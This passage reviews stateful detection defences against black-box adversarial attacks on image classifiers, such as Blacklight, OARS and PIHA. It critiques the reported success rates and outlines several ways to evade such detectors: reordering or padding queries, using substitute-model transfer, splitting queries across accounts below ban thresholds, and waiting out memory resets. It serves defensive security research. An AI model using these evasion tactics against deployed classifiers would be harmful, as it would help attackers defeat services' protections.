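| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet | 35% | 0% |
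| Boundary | ImageNet | 55% | 0% |

The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence about the new system. The same attacks succeeded against Blacklight 82% and 98% of the time in tests by Feng and colleagues, so an attack that never succeeds against Blacklight here was probably badly tuned for this classifier. The ImageNet results are better evidence because the attacks did work against Blacklight there, but no successes in 20 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The test also left out NES and SurFree, the two strongest of the four attacks above on ImageNet.

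Lee, Fang and Chang claim that OARS can produce adversarial images against their system only by adding so much noise that the attack becomes pointless. Their tests don't support this, because OARS produced no adversarial images against the system. They measured only the noise that OARS added to its queries. For the Boundary attack, this noise had a standard deviation of 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 on ImageNet, about twice as much as against Blacklight. If these are brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the noise is about 3% of the scale. The tests of Blacklight and OARS allowed a finished adversarial image to differ from the original by an average of 5%, measured in the same way. The evidence supports the narrower claim that wider spacing made the answers too uninformative for these two attacks.

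These tests included no attacks designed to evade the second phase. The system raises an alarm only when both phases flag the queries, so an attacker has to evade only one. The noisy copies that NES sends in each round are independent, and their scores may show little drift until the attack takes its next step. An attacker could also send such copies in random order or mix in harmless near-copies to break up the pattern. Testing NES against the complete system would be a good start.

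### Attacks that leave no series

An attacker can avoid the search by preparing the adversarial image on a substitute model and sending it once. Training the substitute may take many queries, but these can be ordinary, varied photographs. If the service uses a public model, the attacker can download it and prepare the image without any queries. Stateful detection then has no similar queries to compare, although images made on a substitute often fail against the target.

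Chen, Carlini and Wagner propose combining stateful detection with a defence against transferred attacks, as do Li and colleagues. When Li and colleagues added adversarial training to Blacklight on CIFAR-10, a standard substitute attack never succeeded, because the training had made the classifier more robust.

Spreading queries over many accounts defeats any detector that keeps a separate memory for each account. An attacker can find out how many queries trigger a ban and stop just short of that number on every account. A memory shared across accounts prevents this, but it would stop working if a service divided its traffic between several memories that do not exchange fingerprints.

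Blacklight also clears its memory regularly to save space. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed after a daily reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack in Li and colleagues' tests. That delay would deter almost anyone, but some attacks need very few queries. Feng and colleagues found that the unmodified Square attack succeeded against PIHA, another detector with a shared memory, on 29% of CIFAR-10 images after an average of three queries. A system that waits for 15 similar queries before testing their scores would usually answer all of an attack's queries before running its first test.
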